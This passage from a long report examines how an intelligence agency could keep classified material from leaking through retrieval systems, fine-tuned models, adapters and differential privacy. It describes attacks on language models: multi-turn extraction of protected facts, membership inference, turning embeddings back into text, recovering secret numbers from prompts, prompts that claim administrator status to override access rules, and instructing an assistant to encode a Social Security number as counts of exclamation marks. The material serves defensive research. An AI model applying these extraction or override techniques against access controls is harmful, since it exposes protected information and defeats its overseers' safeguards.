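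*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found that a search with no permission check put forbidden items into 82 percent of 100,000 prompts, while checking permissions first kept them out of all 200,000 prompts tested. Checking first also found more of the relevant material the user was allowed to see, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. In the same tests, a filter between the search and the model also kept out every forbidden item, which seems to conflict with Namboothiri's result. Perhaps Namboothiri counted text that the search returned even if it never reached the model. A late filter can also reveal that forbidden documents exist. If the software retrieves ten passages and removes seven, the analyst may guess from the thin answer that some were withheld.

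Checking for secrets only after the model has written its answer is much worse, because the software must then recognise a secret however it is worded. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated long word-for-word copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from one model. After one question the attacker had recovered only 3.3 percent, so a single-question test would have made the guard look effective.

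Checking access first relies on accurate labels. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5 percent of the labels from a system that treated unlabelled documents as open to all, the model again copied protected passages in roughly a tenth of tests. An agency can avoid this by treating unlabelled documents as closed, but this hides some that its analysts need. The agency can start with the portion markings already on classified documents if the splitting software keeps each marking with its text. But these markings don't show which analysts need a document for their work, so somebody has to record that separately and keep it up to date.

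*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues against letting a language model decide who needs what, and puts a gate with fixed rules in front of the model. The gate never reads the user's request, so clever wording can't influence its decision. Liu and colleagues also cite a test in which an AI filter was less accurate than a simple fixed one.

### Is this document in the store?

Membership inference works on document stores as well as on weights. To test his suspicion of the harbour clerk, the officer could have an accomplice ask Heron about a detail that appears only in the clerk's memo. If the memo is in the store, the search should rank it near the top and the answer should contain the detail. *DCMI* (2025) points out that the search may also return similar documents, which can make a missing document look present. The officer can reduce that risk by choosing an unusual detail.

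These tests need far fewer resources than the strongest attacks on training data. Naseh and colleagues inferred membership from the answers to 30 ordinary questions, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026). *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) presents an attack that uses five and requires no shadow model. The attacker may not need the exact text. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026), an older attack working from paraphrases identified 9.1 percent of the texts in use at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and 31 percent at a rate of 10 percent. The target was a small model, and the paper's own attacks did better in some settings.

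A permission check before the search defeats this attack in most cases. An accomplice without permission to read the memo gets the same answer whether or not the memo is in the store, and one with permission can just open it. The attack is still useful against a system that answers from documents its users can't open, which an agency might build to share conclusions while hiding its sources.

### Text from stored vectors

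An agency should protect a vector as carefully as the text it came from, even though the vector looks like a meaningless list of numbers. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can often turn a vector back into words. In their best setting, they recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts (about 24 words each) exactly, as *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports.

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) explains the method. One model first guesses the text from the stolen vector. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model and compares the new vector with the stolen one. A second model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the attacker repeats the comparison and correction until the two vectors nearly match.

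*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that an attacker needs the embedding model as well as the vectors to reconstruct the text. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, however, because different models arrange meanings in similar patterns. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator between the vectors of two embedding models, trained without any text that both had processed. An attacker can use this method to translate vectors from an unknown model into those of a model he has, then reconstruct the text.

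For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information from as many as 80 percent of the emails they tried, though they tried only 50 and used a language model to judge the results. The reconstructions were rough, but some revealed names, dates and financial details. An email saying that an expense report was ready for approval came back as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement. The translator worked nearly as well with 50,000 stolen vectors as with a million, but barely worked with 10,000. It was also unreliable on specialised language. On medical records, the share of translated vectors closest to the right record ranged from 1 to 100 percent, depending on the pair of models. Intelligence reports full of code names might be hard to translate too, though a foreign service could train on similar reports of its own.

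An intruder who reaches the document store will usually find the text beside the vectors and won't need to reconstruct it from them. Reconstruction is a danger when the two are stored separately, for example if an agency sends its vectors to a search service on a less protected network. The agency should classify vectors at the same level as the text. Deleting a document may also leave its vector behind. Liu and colleagues describe work showing that some databases only mark a deleted vector as unused, leaving it recoverable until an administrator rebuilds the index.

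Encryption that preserves the distances between vectors can make reconstruction much harder while still allowing searches. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, multiplying every vector by a secret number does not help, because the attacker can undo this by rescaling the vectors to a standard length.

### Hints from the prompt

Once the software has put a secret in the prompt, the model may reveal something about it while answering an unrelated request. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would be right half the time.

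None of the stories contained its secret word, but many revealed it through their themes. When the word was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

| Model | Correct choices when told not to reveal the word | Correct choices when told to avoid all associations |
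|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score well below 50 percent still indicates a leak. With the stronger instruction, GPT-5.4 wrote stories so far from its secret word that the guesser nearly always picked the wrong one, and a reader who knew this could reverse the choice and be right 91 percent of the time. With the ordinary instruction, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked little. Two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, showed no detectable leak. Short jokes showed none for any model, partly because some models told the same stock joke for most secrets. Of the five models tested on five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 scored clearly above chance. An intelligence summary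 is more like an essay than a story, so the 79 percent figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary office work.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a secret number, then recovered exact numbers through harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers of the same length. A model told to protect 47 tends to leave 47 out of its lists, which can reveal the number. The researchers trained a small model to recognise this pattern by first testing the attack on secrets they had chosen themselves.

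Fairoze and colleagues recovered every two-digit secret in their test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Claude. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked far less. Even at eight digits, though, the attack got the first digit right 19 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 nano and over 30 percent on Grok 4.1 Fast, compared with 10 percent by chance. Fairoze and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that neither model ever rose above chance for secrets of four digits or more.

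Instructions to keep the secret can cause this kind of leak. On Claude Opus 4.6, the attack did no better than chance when the instruction was terse, but recovered 64 percent of digits when it was long and emphatic. The attack did not recover other numbers in the same prompt that the model hadn't been told to protect. An agency that lists particular facts Heron must never reveal could therefore make those facts easier to find. However, the attacker must know the secret's length and make suitable requests, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

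An attacker who can write instructions to the model can take the more direct approach of telling it to reveal a secret in code. Fairoze and colleagues got an AI personal assistant to encode a nine-digit Social Security number as counts of exclamation marks, which a filter that looked only for the digits would miss. They recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini, although neither model gave the number when they simply asked for it.

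### Who reads the answer

If the Iraq analyst is allowed to read every document in the prompt, she can learn nothing from a hint about one of them, or from their vectors, that she couldn't look up. The prompt can still expose material she isn't meant to see, such as the builders' hidden instructions or notes saved from a colleague's session. A filter also can't stop her from copying out what she is allowed to read, and it may let through ten passages that are harmless individually but reveal a secret together.

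The leaks matter more when the analyst shares an answer. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* describes software that checks permissions when it retrieves a document but doesn't check who will see the output. Suppose the analyst asks Heron for a summary of smuggling at the port in a chat channel shared with an allied navy. The software searches with her permissions and retrieves a report from the source in the customs office, and the allied officers read an answer based on it.

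In that case, the most likely leak is that Heron's output includes a detail from the report and the analyst doesn't notice. Holtzman and West cite a 2024 study in which models disclosed private information 39 to 57 percent of the time despite instructions to protect it, though newer models may do better. Thematic hints are a smaller risk because a reader must already have some idea of what to look for. A counter-intelligence officer with two suspects would have such an idea, much like the guesser choosing between two stories. Recovering an exact number takes repeated requests, so it is a greater risk for a shared assistant that outsiders can query than for a single finished report.

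The agency can prevent most of this by having the software search with the permissions of the least-cleared reader. The analyst would start a new session for the allied summary, and Heron would draft it only from documents that the ally is allowed to see. The summary might leave out her best evidence, so she would have to decide what to add by hand, as analysts do now.

### What retrieval gives up

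German reports that a model trained on an organisation's files could speak the organisation's language fluently and find connections across the files. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, says in the article, "Feed it enough, it knows too much," but adds that a model fed too little can't do its job. German gives no measurements of how much is lost by using retrieval instead, but the way retrieval works suggests where the losses are.

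The search finds a few passages that resemble the question, so it suits questions that a few passages can answer. Smugglers might change ports two weeks after a customs chief retires, and that pattern might be visible across thousands of reports even if nobody has written a report describing it. If Heron's reports average 1,000 tokens, a prompt of 256,000 tokens, the longest in the Social Security experiment, would hold about half a percent of them. Software could go through all 50,000 in batches and tabulate the dates, but only if somebody already suspected a connection. Training might or might not build such a pattern into the weights. If it did, an attacker with the weights could look for it.

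Specialised vocabulary causes trouble during the search. An embedding model trained on public text cannot place a secret code name near the thing it stands for, so a question that uses the plain name may miss reports that use only the code name. A glossary can help with known terms. Training the embedding model on classified reports would probably help more, but it would put secrets into that model's weights.

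Retrieval can handle some material other than text. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* describes systems that turn page images into vectors for search, and Jha and colleagues note that researchers have linked one image-and-text model to audio and depth data. But finding a similar radar trace doesn't enable a language model to interpret it. If a secret sensor produces signals unlike anything in public data, the agency has to train a model on examples of them and then protect the weights.

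## Can one model serve people with different clearances?

MIT Technology Review reported on 17 March 2026 that the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train versions of their models on classified data. Such a model could hold secrets that many of its users aren't authorized to read. Researchers have proposed four approaches. An agency can train a separate model for each set of permissions, load a removable set of weights for each compartment, run two models and trust only what both support, or put every secret in one model and make it refuse unauthorized requests. Only the first two ensure that the weights producing an answer contain no secrets the user isn't authorized to read.

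### The plan to train on secret data

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that copies of the companies' models would be trained in accredited data centres. Before this plan, commercial language models on classified networks could read secret documents but did not learn from them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. A defence official said the Pentagon would first test how well the models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

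Training AI models on classified data could produce more detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard about, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. The article also relays a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that staff could get information they aren't cleared to see if the whole department shares one model. He is not very worried about the secrets reaching the public, because the trained versions would be for military use only.

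The two risks are connected because an insider can pass on the model's answers. If Heron were trained on every compartment's reports, an accomplice on the fisheries desk could ask it about the source in the customs office.

It is unclear whether any of this training has started. According to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, the May agreements cover the use of the companies' AI on classified networks. In September Vincent reported on "government-tuned" models, but those were on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, and Vincent didn't say what data the companies tuned them on. The contracts may eventually show whether training has begun. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They include one contract for OpenAI's work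 on a classified network, and The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

The Pentagon's purchasing policy also complicates the plan. Emil Michael, its research chief, told reporters that relying on one company's model had been a mistake and that the priority was now to have several. What one model learns in training can't simply be transferred to another company's model, so the Pentagon would have to train each supplier's model separately and protect the resulting weights.

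### A model for every combination

The safest design gives each user a model trained only on documents that user may read. But as with separate document libraries, the number of access combinations is a problem. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations, including access to none. With a model for every combination, each compartment's reports would go into the training data of 512 models, and one new report could require updating all of them. The agency needs models only for the combinations that somebody holds, which may be far fewer, but it would have to train another whenever an analyst's access changed to a combination that no existing model covers.

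Splitting the data also makes each model worse. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) measured this in *DOMBA* using recipes, with each of ten kinds of dish treated as a separate access level. They compared models by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On new recipes of a given kind, a model trained only on that kind had a perplexity of 27.9, while a model trained on all ten kinds had 15.6.

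The loss might be smaller for an agency. Segal and colleagues used a 2018 model with 117 million weights that had learned little about cooking beforehand, and they had only about 400 recipes for some dishes. A modern base model would need to learn less from each compartment.

### A removable adapter for each compartment

Full fine-tuning mixes what a model learns from different compartments together in the same numbers. An adapter keeps it separate. In LoRA, the common method, engineers freeze each table of weights W in the base model and train two thin tables, B and A, whose product they add to it:

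adapted weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent as many as W. Removing BA restores the base model exactly.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AdapterSwap, PermLLM and AC-LoRA among the systems that use a separate adapter for each domain of data. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a similar system, LOCKET, and reports tests of how much it leaks. Each request to LOCKET begins with a secret key, which the software turns into a single token. A small network reads the base model's internal state at that token and chooses one adapter. Because the model processes text from left to right, nothing later in the prompt can affect that state, so an attacker can't use the rest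 of the prompt to switch adapters. A request with no valid key goes to an adapter trained on documents with the personal details masked.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained one adapter on European Court of Human Rights cases, another on Yelp reviews and a third on emails from the energy company Enron. They gave the attacker a list of candidate names and a passage with a name missing, and the attacker picked the name to which the model assigned the highest probability. The table shows how often the attacker was right.

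| Passages attacked | Using the adapter trained on them | Using the other two adapters | With no valid key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 29.4% | 7.7% and 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 28.9% | 6.7% and 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Enron emails | 40.6% | 8.0% and 3.9% | 6.1% |

The other two adapters had never trained on the passages, so their results show roughly how often an attacker can guess a name from the context. The results without a key are about the same, which suggests that an attacker in that case could do little more than guess.

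In another test, the attacker had the model generate text and searched it for real personal details. With a valid key, the attacker recovered 3 details from 500 generations and 46 from 15,000. Without one, the attacker never recovered more than 3. However, masking did not hide which documents the agency had used. A membership attack had an AUC of about 0.63 on the masked adapter and 0.69 on the unmasked one, where 0.5 is guessing.

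Protection had little effect on performance for authorised users. Shaaban and Elmahallawy report that perplexity with the right key was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and that choosing the adapter added less than 4 percent to the response time. They tested models with up to 8 billion weights, which are much smaller than the ones an agency would probably use.

The threat model covers an attacker who can adapt his questions but has no valid key. It excludes authorised insiders, because their misuse looks the same as legitimate use. Separate adapters would still confine insiders to their own compartments, which is an advantage over one shared model. But someone who steals a colleague's key can use that colleague's adapter until an administrator cancels the key. The learned network that chooses the adapter seems unnecessary on a classified system. The agency knows who has logged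 in, so a fixed table outside the model could assign the same adapter, and an auditor could check the table line by line.

### Combining adapters

LOCKET loads only one adapter per request, so an analyst cleared for two compartments would have to ask each question twice. The software could instead add both adapters to the base model, giving W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but engineers trained each adapter to work alone. If the customs adapter raises a weight by 0.3 and the naval adapter lowers the same weight by 0.3, the changes cancel and the model may lose something it learned from each compartment.

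A *mixture of experts* avoids this by running the adapters separately and blending their outputs:

y = g₁f₁(x) + g₂f₂(x)

Here f₁(x) and f₂(x) are the two outputs for the input x, and g₁ and g₂ are the shares the software assigns to them. This takes more computing power, and the shares have to suit the question.

Neither method gives the analyst an adapter trained on both compartments. If one compartment's files show a payment to a shipping agent and another's show a vessel changing its name the same week, neither adapter could have learned the connection. A third adapter trained on both sets of files might learn it. But making an adapter for every combination brings back the problem of 1,024 models, although each adapter would be a small file. Somebody would also have to decide whether the combined material is more secret than either part.

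### Two models that must agree

With DOMBA, the system Segal and colleagues propose, every user benefits from all the documents. The agency sorts its compartments into two groups that have no secrets in common and trains a model on each group. To choose the next token, the software then does the following:

1. It gets each model's probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It divides each probability by the geometric mean of all that model's probabilities, which gives the token's *relative probability*, r.
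3. It takes the smaller of the two relative probabilities for each token.
4. It rescales the results to add up to 1.

The probability of a token t is therefore

p(t) = min(r₁(t), r₂(t)) / Σ min(r₁(s), r₂(s))

where the sum runs over every token s. A softer version replaces the minimum with the harmonic mean, 2r₁r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), which is never more than twice the smaller value.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, each the name of a department, and the question is where the source works. Model 1 was trained on the source's reports and Model 2 was not.

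| Department | Model 1 | Model 2 | r₁ | r₂ | Smaller value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | 85% | 25% | 8.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% |
| Each of the other three | 5% | 25% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 20% |

The result still favours customs, but much less than Model 1 does. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so one raised word hardly changes the geometric mean. If the models differed only on that word, almost all of the remaining advantage would therefore disappear.

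A user cleared for the source's compartment needs the full answer, so the agency fine-tunes a copy of Model 2 on the compartment's reports. Both models then favour "customs", and the word appears in the answer.

Segal and colleagues tested DOMBA on the recipes and on reviews of 50 films, with ingredients and actors' names standing in for secrets. Their attacker tried to tell real secrets from decoys by comparing the model's probabilities with the base model's. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

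| Design | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attacker's AUC, recipes | Attacker's AUC, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Two models, ordinary average | 17.8 | 43.6 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Separate model for each topic | 27.9 | 54.2 | Not measured | Not measured |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA predicted text almost as well as the unprotected model and leaked much less, though it still leaked some information. Segal and colleagues also planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in the training data for each topic. In the unprotected film model, only about one in 270 million phrases of the same length was more probable than the planted one. With DOMBA, about one in five was more probable, so an attacker would find it very hard to pick out the planted phrase.

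Segal and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the combined model can raise any token's relative probability above its value in the less informed model, and show that no other way of combining the two models could guarantee a lower limit. The largest rise they observed was 4.69-fold, compared with 13 billion-fold for an ordinary average. But the limit applies to one token at a time, so the relative probability of a three-token name could in the worst case rise about a hundredfold. The limit also rises when the two models disagree about many words at once. The measurements used ordinary recipes and reviews, but a determined attacker would look for prompts that cause such disagreement.

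The biggest obstacle for an intelligence agency is the requirement that the two groups share no secrets. A cable in both groups would get through because both models would support it. If compartments A and B share a secret, and so do B and C, all three must go in the same group. Analysts quote important cables across many files, so nearly every compartment could end up linked to every other. Segal and colleagues expect most organisations to be able to separate their documents, but they haven't tested this.

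### Training one model to refuse

The fourth design trains one model on all the documents and controls only what it outputs. SudoLM, for example, uses further training to limit unauthorised access to what the model has learned. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, average the activations from sample questions for each department to get a reference point called an anchor. When a user asks something, the software measures how far the activations h are from the anchor c for that user's department. If they are close, it does nothing, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, it replaces h with

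h + α(c − h) − β Σ (cⱼ − h)

where the cⱼ are the anchors for departments the user may not access. With the recommended settings, α is 0.6 and β is 0.02, so the activations move most of the way towards the permitted anchor and slightly away from each forbidden one. PERMIT works similarly, but it learns its corrections from examples and confines them to a small set of directions that change with the user's permissions.

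The two teams overlap, and both compared their methods with simply writing the access rules into the prompt.

| Test | Model | Leaks with rules in the prompt | Leaks with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, user impersonates another role | Llama3-8B | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, same test | Qwen3-8B | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, same test | Gemma-7B | 31.0% | 8.4% |
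| PERMIT, ordinary questions | Llama3.1-8B | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| PERMIT, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| PERMIT, prompts that try to override the rules | Llama3.1-8B | 14.0% | 1.0% |

Steering had mixed effects on the quality of permitted answers. In PERMIT's test on ordinary questions, the *F1 score*, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the facts in an answer, hardly changed on Llama (0.828 with steering, 0.832 with rules in the prompt). On Qwen it rose from 0.538 to 0.804. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Gemma, the score for how well answers met permitted requests fell from 0.812 to 0.752. Their method also took 10 to 25 percent longer to answer than an unprotected model.

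Neither paper tested a model that had memorised secrets in training. In PERMIT's tests, the restricted facts were in medical records pasted into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used off-the-shelf models and made-up company questions. Even with no access rules, ordinary questions produced violations only 2.5 to 4.7 percent of the time. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether steering could stop Heron from revealing a report it had memorised in training.

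Steering cannot guarantee that a model will withhold information from users who lack the clearance for it. Training or steering makes a forbidden answer less likely in the situations the engineers tried, but the information behind the answer remains in the model, and nobody can test every prompt. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Claude's safeguards failed in this way in the Harry Potter experiment. Someone who steals the weights can also switch the steering off.

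The prompts in these tests were also much weaker than a determined attacker's. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, although the attacker they describe can ask any number. A typical attack in the PERMIT tests told the model to pretend that the user was an administrator. Sun and colleagues say that attackers who adapt may bypass PERMIT, and recommend it as an addition to ordinary access control rather than a replacement.

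### When a secret gets into the wrong weights

Suppose a clerk puts a Top Secret cable in the folder of Secret reports that the agency uses to train Heron. Officials call this *spillage*, which means that classified information has entered a system not cleared to hold it. An administrator can delete the file and its vector from a document store. If the cable has already changed Heron's weights, the agency can retrain the model without the cable, remove an adapter trained on it, or try to erase its effect on the weights.

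Retraining is the most reliable option. The agency discards Heron and fine-tunes the base model again without the cable. This takes far less work than building a language model from scratch, but how much depends on the design. With a separate model for every combination of ten compartments, a cable filed under one compartment would contaminate up to 512 models. With DOMBA, every user's pair of models includes a version of the contaminated one, so the agency would have to retrain that model and every version made from it. Even then, facts from the cable could remain in other reports that quote it.

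If the agency uses adapters, it needs to delete only the one trained on that folder. The base model never changed, so analysts in other compartments can keep working while engineers train a replacement. But in a system like LOCKET, the adapter for requests without a key may have been trained on a masked copy of the same cable, so the agency would have to delete that adapter too. Shaaban and Elmahallawy also recommend keeping backups of every adapter, and each backup made since the spill would contain the cable's effects, as might any smaller model distilled from Heron's answers.

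*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the cable's influence without starting again. In a simple version, engineers train the model to predict the cable badly while still predicting other text well, by minimising

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes against the cable. Shaaban and Elmahallawy describe a more targeted method, Proactive Privacy Amnesia, which picks out the personal details most at risk, makes the model forget them, and then trains it further to restore its usefulness.

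Unlearned material can come back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, and the models recovered many of the others. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, could also bring back forgotten material. An agency might therefore accidentally undo the unlearning when it puts a model on a small device.

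Checking whether unlearning has worked is also hard. In the LOCKET experiments, Gemma-2-2B, which had not been through unlearning, reproduced none of the personal details from the court cases when the attacker asked it to generate text. But when the attacker gave it 50 candidate names for a gap in a passage, it ranked the right one first 66 percent of the time. An inspector who only asked Heron to recite the cable could therefore approve it while it still exposed the source's name. Until the agency has trained a clean replacement, unlearning may reduce the danger, but the agency should still protect the old weights as if they contained the cable.

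## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a trained model. This limit is mathematically proven and holds even against an attacker who has the weights or uses a method nobody has invented yet. But differential privacy doesn't hide a fact that many records repeat, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. It can also greatly reduce accuracy. In 2025 Google released a language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It scored 11 percent on a test of trivia questions, compared with 40 percent for an ordinary Google model of about the same size.

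### The definition

Suppose the agency trains Heron either on all 50,000 of its smuggling reports or on the same reports with one removed. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could produce many different models. Training is differentially private if every possible model is almost as likely with that report as without it.

More exactly, a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

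Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε is also known as the *privacy budget*. At ε = 0.1, including the report can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 2, at most about 7.4 times. δ is a small allowance for results that break this rule, and it should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one randomly chosen report out of 50,000 in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, even though it exposed a report every time.

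### Training with noise

McKenna, Huang and colleagues set out the usual method in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). It changes ordinary training in three places, by clipping, adding noise and keeping an account:

1. The software picks a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, it computes the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's loss on that example.
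3. It clips each gradient. If the list, treated as a vector, is longer than a fixed limit, the software shrinks it to that limit.
4. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the result.
5. It uses the noisy average to adjust the weights, then starts again with a new batch.
6. A separate program, the *privacy accountant*, tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

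In a toy model with two weights, the gradient from one report might be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Clipping it to a maximum length of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The gradient from a second report is (0.3, −0.4), which is under the limit and stays unchanged. The average of the two is (0.45, 0.2), and adding noise of (0.2, −0.3) changes it to (0.65, −0.1). Clipping limits how far an unusual report can move the weights, and the noise hides the small effect it still has.

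The noise in this example is large enough to reverse the direction of one change. Bigger batches help because the noise needed to hide one training example has less effect on an average over many. Google trained its VaultGemma model with batches of about 518,000 text sequences. Heron has only 50,000 reports, so even if every training step used all of them, the same amount of noise would affect the average about ten times as much.

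Privacy losses add up across analyses of the same data. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft written for the standards institute NIST (Near and Darais, 2023), gives the simplest rule, which is to add the ε values. Ten analyses at ε = 0.1 therefore use up a budget of 1. Training can take 100,000 steps, so privacy accounting uses tighter bounds than plain addition. The agency also has to count later training on the same reports, so if it retrains Heron every month, each new version uses more of the budget.

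Querying the finished model doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this follows from *post-processing invariance*, which means that no calculation on the trained model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. An accomplice can therefore ask Heron a million questions, or distil it, without learning more about any one training report than the guarantee allows. Storing the weights at lower precision can reverse unlearning, but it doesn't weaken differential privacy. The guarantee covers only the training data, however, so Heron can still leak passages pasted into its prompt.

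### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would say "this record was in the training data". If the record was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

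true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, ε = 2 therefore limits an attack's true-positive rate to about 0.74 percent, ignoring δ. The attack on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 model reached 98 percent at the same false-positive rate. At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298 percent, which has no effect because a true-positive rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

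The same factor, e^ε, limits how far a positive result can raise the odds that a record was in the data. An attacker who starts with even odds can be right at most 1 / (1 + e^−ε) of the time, according to *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024).

| ε | Most members identified at 0.1% false positives | Most often right, starting from even odds | Highest chance that an accusation is right if 1 candidate in 100 is a member |
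|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% | 97% |

The third column shows the risk in the harbour clerk's case. If the officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the memo is in Heron's data, an attack could still leave him 88 percent sure at ε = 2. This is the worst case the proof allows, and known attacks may be much less effective.

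### What counts as one record

The guarantee applies to a *unit of privacy*, which the engineers choose. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 780 words. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for each sequence. Two copies of the same sequence count as separate units, and the training data included some documents up to seven times.

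If k records contain the same secret, its protection weakens from ε to kε. Suppose the agency trains Heron at ε = 2 for each report, and five reports say that the source works in the customs office. Removing that fact means changing all five reports, so its protection is only ε = 10. The multiplier e^10 is about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. The allowance δ can grow even faster, in this example from one in 100,000 to about 15 percent. Guaranteeing ε = 2 for the fact itself would require ε = 0.4 for each report, and so more noise.

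To protect facts that many reports restate, the agency could choose a larger unit, such as all reports from one source, and cap the number of reports per source or clip their combined gradient. But if 50,000 reports came from 500 sources, the software would have to hide each source among 500 units instead of 50,000, which takes far more noise. A fact may also arrive separately from a clerk, an intercepted call and an ally. Grouping by source would not link those reports, so somebody would have to find every report that states or implies the fact. *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide to private training, says that choosing the unit is hard.

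### Facts the model is supposed to state

Suppose only one report names a source, and versions of Heron trained without that report would give the name in one answer in a million. At ε = 2, a version trained with the report would give the name in at most 7.4 answers in a million, ignoring δ and averaging over possible training runs. That rate is too low to be useful to a spy or to an analyst who needs the name for her work.

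If 300 reports give the name, private training may let Heron learn it, but the guarantee then gives the name no useful protection. Differential privacy also can't reveal the name to a cleared analyst while hiding it from an accomplice on the fisheries desk, because both query the same weights. A fact that some analysts must be able to look up belongs in the document store, where software can check permissions.

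Near and Darais point out more generally that differential privacy does not prevent inferences that someone could make without a particular person's data. Patterns in other people's records exposed patients who had refused to take part in the warfarin study. A foreign intelligence service could likewise use a pattern in the agency's recruitment to identify a clerk whose file was never in the data. Facts about the whole dataset can leak for the same reason.

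Differential privacy does not protect against model extraction. Google published all of VaultGemma's weights without weakening the guarantee for its training sequences, because that guarantee already assumes the attacker has the weights. An attacker who copies a Heron trained with differential privacy gets all its skills, and only the individual reports are protected. Similarly, an attacker could still recover the ship classifier's four numbers with four questions, however the agency had trained it.

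### What VaultGemma lost

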